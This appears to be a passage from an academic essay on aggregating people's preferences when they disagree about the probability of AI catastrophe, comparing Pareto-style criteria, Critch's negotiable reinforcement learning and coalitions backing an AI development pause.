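The criterion has two forms. In the welfare form, the government first chooses how much weight to give each person's utility. One option is then better than another if its total expected utility is at least as high under every weighted average of people's beliefs, and higher under at least one. If each person's utility gets equal weight, not betting is better than betting, whoever is right about the pillow.

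Not fighting is likewise better than the duel. This result doesn't depend much on how the two men's utilities are weighted. The averages of their beliefs put the first man's chance of winning between 15 and 85 per cent. Even at 85 per cent, the duel gives him an expected utility of only 0.10 and his opponent −4.1, so not fighting is better under the criterion unless a government counts his utility at least 41 times as heavily as his opponent's.

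Ana and Ben's programme scores 7 − 110P, where P is the probability of catastrophe. The averages of their beliefs run from 1 to 40 per cent, so the score runs from 5.9 down to −37. Because the score changes sign within this range, the criterion leaves the programme and refusal unranked. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Bob instead thinks the pillow is probably poisonous. If he is right, cutting it open brings a $100 benefit by removing a public danger. The bet's total is negative under Joe's belief and positive under Bob's, so the criterion can't rank it.

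The belief-neutral criterion never overturns a unanimous vote on a catastrophe that everyone dreads, as long as everyone's utility has a positive weight. Suppose everyone accepts. Society's threshold is an average of people's thresholds, so it is at least as high as the lowest one. The person with the lowest threshold has a doom estimate below that threshold, so society would also accept at her estimate, and refusal can't be better at every belief. The same argument in reverse applies to unanimous refusals. Carol and Dan both oppose their programme, though separate averaging favours launching it. The programme scores 469 at Carol's estimate and −158 at Dan's, so the belief-neutral criterion gives a government no reason to launch it.

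A government can get a ranking by narrowing the range of beliefs it considers, which Brunnermeier and colleagues allow when the government has good grounds. If it could rule out every probability below 7 per cent, refusal would be better than Ana and Ben's programme at every remaining probability, so it would not have to decide between 10 per cent and 40. But with AI it is often hard to judge whether the low estimates are credible, so ruling them out may be no easier than choosing a probability.

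### Efficiency at every belief

The second form of the criterion needs no weights on people's utilities. An option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, at every average of people's beliefs, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from one belief to another. For example, both men would do better by Joe's belief if they left the pillow alone and Bob gave Joe $80, and by Bob's belief if they left it alone and Joe gave Bob $80. An option is *belief-neutral efficient* if no such alternative exists at any of these averages, and many options are neither efficient nor inefficient in this sense.

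The result then depends on whether people can compensate one another. If the duellists can only fight or go home, the duel narrowly avoids being classed as inefficient, because at a probability of 85 per cent the first man would rather fight. If the second man could pay him a small amount to stay away, the duel would be inefficient at every belief.

Compensation makes a larger difference in Ana and Ben's case. Without it, their programme counts as efficient, because Ben would want it at any probability up to 50 per cent and refusing it would make him worse off. One such person is enough for a programme to count as efficient, even if it would be a disaster for everybody else. If Ana could pay Ben to give it up, both would prefer that deal at 40 per cent but not at 1 per cent, so the programme would be neither efficient nor inefficient. Nobody has a practical way to compensate the whole world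 for stopping or launching an AI programme, so the welfare form seems more suitable, even though it needs weights.

Brunnermeier and colleagues ignore what people prefer given their own beliefs because they assume the government knows some of those beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. The assumption suits the duel, where two men are each at least 85 per cent sure of winning the same fight. Ana's and Ben's estimates can't both be right, but this doesn't show that either is biased. The criterion also can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. If Ana and Ben both put the risk at 1 per cent when the evidence supported 40 per cent, the programme would still pass.

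### Whether each would advise the other to accept

Another test is whether an agreement is made in good faith. Gayer and colleagues imagine a woman who tells her father about a deal that looks good to her only because she disagrees with the other party about the facts. He replies that if her beliefs are right, she should have told the other party to stay away. This leads to a stricter rule, Unanimity Pareto, under which each person involved must prefer the option according to everyone's beliefs, not only their own.

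Their example resembles the case of Ana and Ben. Ada has an idea for a company and is 90 per cent sure it will succeed, but she would have to work sixteen hours a day for three years. Babbage, who runs a venture capital fund, puts the chance at 30 per cent and is happy to invest for half the profit. The deal passes the No-Betting test, since both would sign if they shared Ada's optimism. But by Babbage's estimate Ada may be making a terrible mistake, and although he is glad that such people exist, he would tell his own daughter not to do it.

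Ben is in Babbage's position. At his estimate of 40 per cent, the AI programme is worth 2 − 40 = −38 to Ana, so he is voting for something he should expect to be very bad for her. Ana does not have this problem, because at her estimate the programme is worth 4.9 to Ben. The rule supports neither the programme nor the duel, in which each man expects the other to die.

For a catastrophe that everyone dreads, the rule supports going ahead exactly when the highest doom estimate in the group is below the lowest tolerance threshold. This is the same condition under which the disagreement about facts is harmless. The rule also avoids the problem with stages, because if each of two steps is better for everyone by everyone's beliefs, then taking both is too.

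This rule has two drawbacks. First, whoever applies it must find out what people believe as well as what they value. This matters with extinction, because Ben's votes are as consistent with a doom estimate of 1 per cent as with one of 40 per cent. Second, in a large population, a single extreme estimate can stop the rule from supporting a programme. If one citizen in a million is certain of doom, no programme that could end in catastrophe will pass, however good the evidence that it is safe.

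### Giving society a range of probabilities

A government could also judge options by a range of probabilities, as the two politicians weighing a reform did. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) work out in *Robust Social Decisions* which ranges are acceptable when individuals may have ranges too.

They illustrate their results with a European climate policy. Suppose the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the British government thinks it is between 40 and 60 per cent. To respect every preference the two governments share, the European Commission has to stay within the overlap, from 40 to 50 per cent. Ana's estimate of 1 per cent and Ben's of 40 per cent do not overlap.

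Danan and colleagues therefore restrict the principle to *common-taste* options, whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way, apart from the zero and unit of the utility scale. Two designs for an AI system that could lead only to success or catastrophe would qualify, because Ana and Ben both prefer success. If both preferred the first design, it would be because both thought it less likely to end in catastrophe, and society should prefer it too. Going ahead and refusing don't qualify, because on a scale from 0 for catastrophe to 100 for success, refusal is worth 98 to Ana and 50 to Ben.

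This *common-taste Pareto* principle holds if and only if society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and every probability in society's range is a weighted average of probabilities that people find plausible. The Commission could use any range between 10 and 60 per cent. For Ana and Ben, the government could use the whole range from 1 to 40 per cent, part of it, or a single probability within it. If it uses the whole range, it applies the belief-neutral criterion, which *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes as a special case of Danan and colleagues' framework. If it uses only 20.5 per cent, it averages beliefs and values separately. The principle permits both, so it doesn't determine whether to go ahead.

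Danan and colleagues also describe how to turn an incomplete ranking into a complete one. Society scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over the range, and the weight α on the lowest measures its caution. For Ana and Ben's programme the score is

α × (−37) + (1 − α) × 5.9,

which is positive only if α is below about 0.14. Full caution, with α equal to 1, amounts to a precautionary principle and means refusing.

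Choosing α brings back the choice that the range was meant to avoid, because here it has the same effect as choosing a probability of 1 + 39α per cent. α is therefore the weight on Ben's estimate. The implied probability can also differ between decisions. The rival programme described earlier succeeds only if the first would end in catastrophe, so its worst case is a *low* probability of catastrophe. A fully cautious government would therefore treat the same event as 40 per cent likely when judging the first programme and 1 per cent likely when judging the second.

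### Agreeing not to judge

The two politicians shared a range of probabilities but withheld judgement for incompatible reasons, so unanimity can be spurious even when people share the same imprecise beliefs.

Suppose people share a range of more than one probability, and each person cares about some choice between outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if society must then withhold a judgement whenever all of them do, it can give weight to only one person's utilities.

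They solve this by applying the principle only to common-taste options. The restricted principle sets a minimum size for society's range, whereas Danan and colleagues' principle sets a maximum. Whichever plausible probability we pick from each person, society's range must contain some weighted average of the picks.

Suppose again that Ana considers everything from 0.5 to 10 per cent plausible and Ben everything from 5 to 60 per cent. If we take the lowest figure from each, the rule requires society's range to contain a figure between 0.5 and 5 per cent. Taking the highest from each, it must also contain one between 10 and 60 per cent. Since a range has no gaps, it must include everything from 5 to 10 per cent. Society's threshold of 6.4 per cent falls within that interval, so no range acceptable under this rule would let the government rank the programme against refusal.

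### How the tests treat the two gambles

The next table assumes equal weights on the utilities as they stand. "No ranking" means that the test supports neither option.

| Test | The duel | Ana and Ben's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Full *ex ante* Pareto principle | Fight | Go ahead |
| Separate averaging, equal belief weights | Don't fight | Refuse |
| No-Betting Pareto | No ranking | Go ahead |
| Belief-neutral criterion, welfare form | Don't fight | No ranking |
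| Unanimity Pareto | No ranking | No ranking |
| Common-taste Pareto with a social range | Don't fight | Depends on the range |

Only the full Pareto principle supports the duel. The tests' results differ much more for the AI programme, where the two people fear the same event. A test can also fail to support the duel without ranking going home above it. Under No-Betting Pareto, the duellists' agreement gives society no reason to favour the fight, but going home doesn't dominate fighting either, because neither man wants to go home. Only separate averaging, the belief-neutral criterion and common-taste Pareto rank going home higher.

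### When the default decides

A government that can't rank two options still ends up with one of them. So when a test leaves Ana and Ben's programme unranked, the government gets whichever option happens by default.

Brunnermeier and colleagues propose that a planner should choose a belief-neutral efficient option if there is one, avoid an inefficient one, and otherwise leave the market alone. This is reasonable advice about financial trades, but its effect on AI depends on who is building the system. If a private company is developing it, leaving the market alone means letting the company continue, and a pause counts as intervention. If the government would have to fund the programme, leaving the market alone means nobody builds it. Ana and Ben could face the same gains, losses and probabilities in both cases, yet the programme would go ahead only in the first.

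Full caution favours a pause only if pausing is safe. The examples give refusal a value of 0 in every state, but a real pause might let a less careful rival take the lead, or leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. If people disagree about those dangers too, the worst case for refusing could be worse than the worst case for going ahead.

People are likely to disagree about the default for much the same reasons they disagree about the programme. Someone like Felix, who is old and ill, may see a pause as an intervention that removes his best hope of a cure. Carol may see the programme as the intervention, since it exposes her to a risk of death she has refused. Each can say the burden of proof lies with the other.

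A government that chooses the default by comparing the possible mistakes has still chosen a social probability, because the comparison always gives the same answer as averaging the two estimates with equal weights. If the true probability of catastrophe is 40 per cent, Ana and Ben lose 37 in expected utility by going ahead. If it is 1 per cent, they lose 5.9 by refusing. The first loss is much larger, so refusal looks like the safer default.

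Some arguments for a default don't depend on a probability. One is Carol's appeal to consent. Another is that a government can reverse a pause when it learns more, but can't reverse an extinction. This second argument is strongest when the pause is short and research is likely to bring the estimates closer together. It is weaker if the disagreement would last for decades, because a long pause is also irreversible for people like Felix.

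Abstentions may sometimes help when the odds are known but people are unsure of their own values, the case covered in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026). Suppose some citizens prefer a pause and the rest can't decide, perhaps because they don't know how much they would value living a thousand years. The ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply, since the citizens have no shared preference. But none of them thinks that going ahead is at least as good as pausing, and under the paper's principle society must not judge it so either. That would count against making the programme the default. However, when people abstain because they are unsure of the odds, their agreement may be as spurious as the two politicians'.

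A vote doesn't remove the problem, because a voting rule can have its own default. If nine people need a two-thirds majority to launch a programme, the status quo continues unless six vote for it. Nakada and colleagues apply a version of the belief-neutral idea to such rules. They require that, under every belief the planner considers possible, at least one voter has a better than even chance of getting the result she wants. The two-thirds rule fails this requirement if the planner thinks it possible that exactly five of the nine, chosen at random each time, will favour each proposal. Every proposal would then fail, and each voter would get her way only four times in nine. If the planner can't rule out any belief about how people will vote, the only rules that meet the requirement are majority rules that never produce a tie, with or without extra weight for some voters. Simple majority rule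 among the nine is one of them, and it favours neither building nor pausing.

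## The case for honouring agreement reached on different beliefs

Every test so far except the full *ex ante* Pareto principle lets an official disregard something that everyone wants. The case for honouring such agreements begins with what she would have to tell the people she overrules.

Ana and Ben both want the AI programme, and each expects to gain 1 from it. If the official refuses because their doom estimates average 20.5 per cent, she acts on a figure that neither believes. She can't tell Ana that the danger is too great, because Ana has considered it and puts it at 1 per cent. Nor can she tell Ben that he is being reckless, since the programme is a good gamble for him even at his own estimate of 40 per cent.

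Respecting someone's judgement normally means respecting her beliefs as well as her tastes. A woman who leaves a secure job to open a restaurant may be more confident of success than her friends, but they don't think this entitles them to stop her. If they respected her wish to run a restaurant but insisted on using their own estimate of its chances, they would be making the decision for her.

Overruling people would be easier to defend if some authority knew the true probability of AI catastrophe, but nobody does. Well-informed groups have given median estimates from 0.12 to 20 per cent, and the choice between two ways of averaging estimates can reverse the decision. The official also has to choose how much weight to give each person's utility. Someone who doubts that she will make these judgements better than Ana and Ben has a reason to let their agreement stand, even though at least one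 of them must be badly wrong about the danger.

This argument is a stronger reason to permit what people agree to do than to approve of it. An official could agree with Gilboa and colleagues that the duellists' agreement doesn't justify their duel, and still let them fight because they are risking their own lives. But she can't merely permit a programme that the government itself would run.

### What a vote adds to a preference

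Mongin's argument is about shared preferences, which he distinguishes from the unanimous decisions that democratic sovereignty requires a government to carry out. He imagines an electorate that unanimously chooses a president, X. Some voters like X best, but others prefer W or Z and vote for X strategically. A few may even think X is the worst of the three. The voters have no common preference, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply, but X is still the legitimate president.

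If votes can make X legitimate when voters' preferences conflict, it is hard to see why conflicting beliefs should make a vote illegitimate. Mongin nearly concedes this. He thinks spurious unanimity probably creates a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not one serious enough to call democratic sovereignty itself into question. He adds that the issue in politics is really spurious majorities, which he considers common in the history of Western democracies.

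A unanimous vote for the AI programme could therefore oblige a government to run it, even if the same people's support in an opinion poll would not. Someone who tells a pollster that she likes the idea does not authorise the programme. A voter knows that it may go ahead because of her vote, and under a unanimity rule she could stop it by voting no.

Legitimacy of this kind isn't evidence that the programme is good. An official can think a vote was a mistake and carry out the result anyway, as officials often do after elections. She can also explain her doubts and ask people to vote again. Either way, she can accept Mongin's view that the agreement gives her no reason to rank the programme above refusal.

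The defence also weakens quickly once the vote is less than unanimous, as any national vote on AI would be. If a majority outvotes Carol, she has not authorised anyone to risk her life.

### A machine that serves two people

People with different beliefs may also want to share control of an AI system. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what they should agree to. Two parties, such as two countries, build a machine to act for both. Before switching it on, they choose its *policy*, a rule for what it will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would raise one party's expected utility without lowering the other's, where each party's expected utility is calculated from its own beliefs.

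The machine can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set. It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative. Here E₁ is an average taken with the first party's probabilities and E₂ one taken with the second party's.

Now let Pᵢ(o) be the probability that party i gave in advance to the machine's observing o. (If the observation depends on what the machine has done, this is the probability given those actions.) Each party's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations:

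Eᵢ[Uᵢ] = Σ Pᵢ(o) × Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o].

So after observing o, the machine should do whatever maximises

w₁P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

The machine thus evaluates each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies the weight on each party's interests by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine observed. If the parties share all their beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's, which uses fixed weights.

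Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights, and the machine runs a safety test that may produce a warning. Ana put the chance of a warning at 10 per cent and Ben put it at 60. If the warning appears, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's moves from 1:1 to 0.10:0.60, or 1:6. If it doesn't, the ratio moves to 0.90:0.40, or 9:4.

The shift can determine whether the machine launches the programme. Suppose Ana thinks the warning is uninformative, so her estimate of the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 per cent either way. Ben's would rise from 40 to 55 per cent after a warning and fall to 17.5 without one. Launching after a warning is then worth 1 to Ana and −0.5 to Ben. With equal weights the total is 0.5 and the machine launches, but with weights of 1:6 the total is 1 − 3 = −2 and it does not.

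Before the test, the plan to stop after a warning is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to Ana and 0.4 × 3.25 = 1.3 to Ben. Their total is 2.2, compared with 2 if the machine launches whatever happens. Ana expects to lose only 0.1, because she thinks a warning is unlikely.

### The bet inside the agreement

Critch interprets the changing weights as the settlement of a bet. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing. No robot that keeps its weights fixed can give both of them an expected 27.

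A critic of spurious unanimity could use the same example to argue against honouring the agreement. The whole cake is worth 30 to whoever gets it, whereas two halves are worth 40 in total, so the bet reduces the total value by 10 whatever the cake's colour. If Alice and Bob shared a probability that the cake was red, Alice would want the bet only if that probability were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3. No shared probability would make them both want the bet, so the agreement fails the No-Betting test, as the duel does.

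Ana and Ben's arrangement also relies on incompatible expectations. Ana will have 1/7 of the total weight after a warning and 9/13 without one. Ana and Ben each expect, by their own probabilities, to have about 64 per cent of the weight on average. Their expected shares add up to 127 per cent, much as the duellists' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to at least 170.

The critic can also object that, after the warning, the machine gives Ben's welfare six times as much weight as Ana's, although predicting a test result doesn't make anyone's life matter more. It is reasonable to trust Ben's forecasts more after the warning, but updating a linear average of the two estimates would do that. Critch admits that this weighting is a little counterintuitive. He shows that the machine acts as though it were unsure which of two packages is correct: Ana's beliefs together with her interests,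 or Ben's beliefs together with his. He notes that philosophers often consider it a mistake to mix facts and values in this way.

A defender can answer that Ana chose the arrangement freely because she expected to do better under it. There is also a practical argument. Critch and Russell want rival countries to share AI systems instead of racing to build their own, which requires each country to find sharing attractive.

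The two rival blocs described earlier show how much this could matter. Each values the race at 0.32, so a treaty worth 0 can't tempt either of them. Suppose that a joint project would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 1 and give control to the bloc whose designs did better in trials. If each is 80 per cent sure that its own designs would win, the project is worth

0.99 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.01 × 5 = 0.594 − 0.05 = 0.544

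to each, so both prefer it to the race. At any shared belief about who would win, the blocs' values add up to −0.1 for the project, −0.5 for the race and 0 for the treaty. The critic is right that the treaty would be best. But if the blocs won't sign it, even the critic should prefer their bet to the race.

Critch and Russell note that the deal helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold it once they know who won the bet. After a warning, Ana still wants to launch but has only a seventh of the weight, and a country in her position might try to take back control.

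### When the bet is about extinction

The arrangement works much less well if the machine's observation is the catastrophe itself. If the catastrophe happens, Ben's prediction was 40 times as good as Ana's, so the weights move to 1:40. But if everyone is dead, the machine can no longer do anything for him. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the weights move to 99:60 in Ana's favour. Critch's theorem remains true, but the shift offers Ben nothing, because he loses influence in the only case where influence is worth having.

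Earlier signs can settle a bet if they appear while the machine can still change course and the two people predict them differently. Such signs may be scarce, since the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration found none that they expected to resolve much of their disagreement by 2030.

Ana could instead pay Ben in advance, so that he can spend the money before any catastrophe. Suppose she gives him £100 now and he promises to repay £130 on a fixed date if there has been no catastrophe. Assume that a pound is worth the same to both of them now and later, provided they are alive. Ben expects to repay 0.6 × £130 = £78, so he expects to gain £22. Ana expects to receive 0.99 × £130 = £128.70, so she expects to gain £28.70. Any repayment between about £101 and £167 would give them both an expected gain.

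The loan settles a bet about money but leaves the programme as dangerous as before. If Ben is right, the £100 won't help the people who die, including Ana. Ben's willingness to borrow is also weak evidence of what he believes, since he might be short of cash. The critic sees the loan as just another bet, like Ann and Bill's on the price of oil.

### Agreeing on a policy without sharing reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a much more favourable view than Mongin of people who agree for different reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls an agreement *incompletely theorized* when people accept a result, and perhaps a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. One person may want to protect endangered species because she thinks humans have duties to nature, and another because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

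He also describes how the United States Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines. Its seven members disagreed about which crimes were worse, and they had no evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime rates. They gave up on a general theory of punishment and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had passed before.

Sunstein argues that people who disagree deeply still have to live together, and that they show respect by not attacking one another's convictions unnecessarily. He adds that members of the losing side "lose a decision, but not the world", because the court has not rejected their whole outlook. An official who had to examine everybody's reasons, as Mongin's observer does, would give up some of these benefits.

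But Sunstein writes mainly about disagreements over values and principles. A species can deserve protection for its own sake and also be a source of medicine, whereas Ana's and Ben's estimates can't both be right. Sunstein accepts that agreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome, and that people may properly challenge convictions that rest on demonstrable errors of fact. This exception helps little with AI catastrophe, because nobody can yet demonstrate whose estimate is wrong.

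In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea to AI policy, including disputes that arise from scientific uncertainty. They want researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about long-term catastrophe. They recommend setting a disagreement aside when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups might support stricter norms for publishing AI research, the first because criminals could misuse published work and the second because it could hasten the open development of dangerous systems.

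*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows how broad such a coalition can be. One of its 33 principles would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the campaign group Pause AI, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

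Two of its backers give different reasons in a press release by Hardin (2026), *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, talks about harm to children, lost jobs and the concentration of power among a few billionaires. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace people and their families.

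These reasons differ but don't conflict, because AI could take people's jobs and weaken their families at the same time. Their agreement looks more like the one about endangered species than the one about the bridge. Other signatories may hold conflicting forecasts, but a list of names doesn't show whether they do.

The signatories could easily come into conflict later. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, those who feared only a loss of human control would want to lift the ban, while those who object to replacing people might want to keep it. The requirement of public support postpones this disagreement without settling it.

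Stix and Maas expect this kind of trouble and regard such agreements as a stopgap. They call them brittle because the parties may not know which future question will divide them. They also warn against agreeing on vague principles. Everyone can endorse "responsible AI development" without committing to anything, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests would require companies to do something. The declaration's ban is fairly concrete by this standard, but the conditions for lifting it are not.

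### People who never agreed

These defences are most convincing when the people who agree also bear the losses. The duellists nearly meet this condition, but Ana and Ben don't if their programme could kill everyone. Respecting their judgement may justify letting them risk their own lives, but not Carol's. A vote has a similar limit, because it can't show the consent of children, foreigners or people not yet born.

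Critch's theorem covers only the machine's owners. Other people have no weight of their own and matter only if an owner cares about them. He points out that a policy of serving one owner and ignoring the other is also Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't ensure fairness even between the two. Two countries could share an AI system under a Pareto-optimal policy and still endanger the rest of the world.

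Extending the agreement to everybody affected would help Carol, but it wouldn't work for future people, because the *ex ante* principle judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs and people who don't exist yet have no doom estimates. Suppose future people would together gain 20 from the programme if it went well and lose 980 in a catastrophe, though some philosophers deny that people lose anything by never being born. The programme is then worth 20 − 10 = 10 to them at Ana's estimate and 20 − 400 = −380 at Ben's. Ana and Ben each expect to gain 1 themselves, so the total is positive only if the probability used for future people is below 2.2 per cent.

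Somebody therefore has to choose a probability on their behalf. This badly weakens the argument that a government should avoid choosing one and leave people to judge for themselves, because it can avoid choosing only by ignoring everyone who is unable to judge.

Restricting AI also affects people who never agreed to it. Felix might die without the cure he hopes for, whatever the signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* think. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters published with the declaration, 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe, so almost a third did not choose that position. A ban is easier to reverse than extinction, but it might not be reversed in time to help Felix.

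### Once people compare their beliefs

Some agreements would end if the people involved compared their views. The two people who drew white balls from Mongin's urn both reverse their answers once they hear each other's. Ana would change her yes almost as easily. If she took a weighted average of her doom estimate and Ben's, giving his more than about 2.6 per cent of the weight, her new estimate would pass 2 per cent and she would vote no. Ben would become keener to vote yes as he moved towards her view.

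Respect for Ana's judgement is therefore a reason to tell her Ben's estimate and his reasons for it before counting her vote. If she still says yes, an official will find it harder to justify overruling her. The adversarial collaboration showed that disagreements about AI can persist after people hear each other's reasons. Comparing beliefs will expose spurious agreements that depend on people not having heard the other side, though some spurious agreements may remain.

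Critch assumes that the parties have already compared their beliefs and that neither wants to change its mind as a result. He considers this unrealistic when one party has made observations that the other hasn't, and suggests that a party might give up some control over the machine in return for that information. He also warns that the parties may misreport their beliefs to get better terms. Until the parties have dealt with both problems, his theorem doesn't show that their deal is good even by their own standards.

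Incompletely theorized agreements are the most vulnerable to this difficulty, because they work partly by leaving reasons undiscussed. Stix and Maas acknowledge that an early agreement on one policy might cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. The declaration's backers did have some chance to compare their views, since according to Hardin they wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it.

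People can sensibly leave their reasons undiscussed when they disagree about religion or the good life and their shared policy doesn't depend on who is right. This is much harder to defend when the policy depends on how likely everyone is to die. Ana would want to hear Ben's estimate before voting, because it might change her vote.
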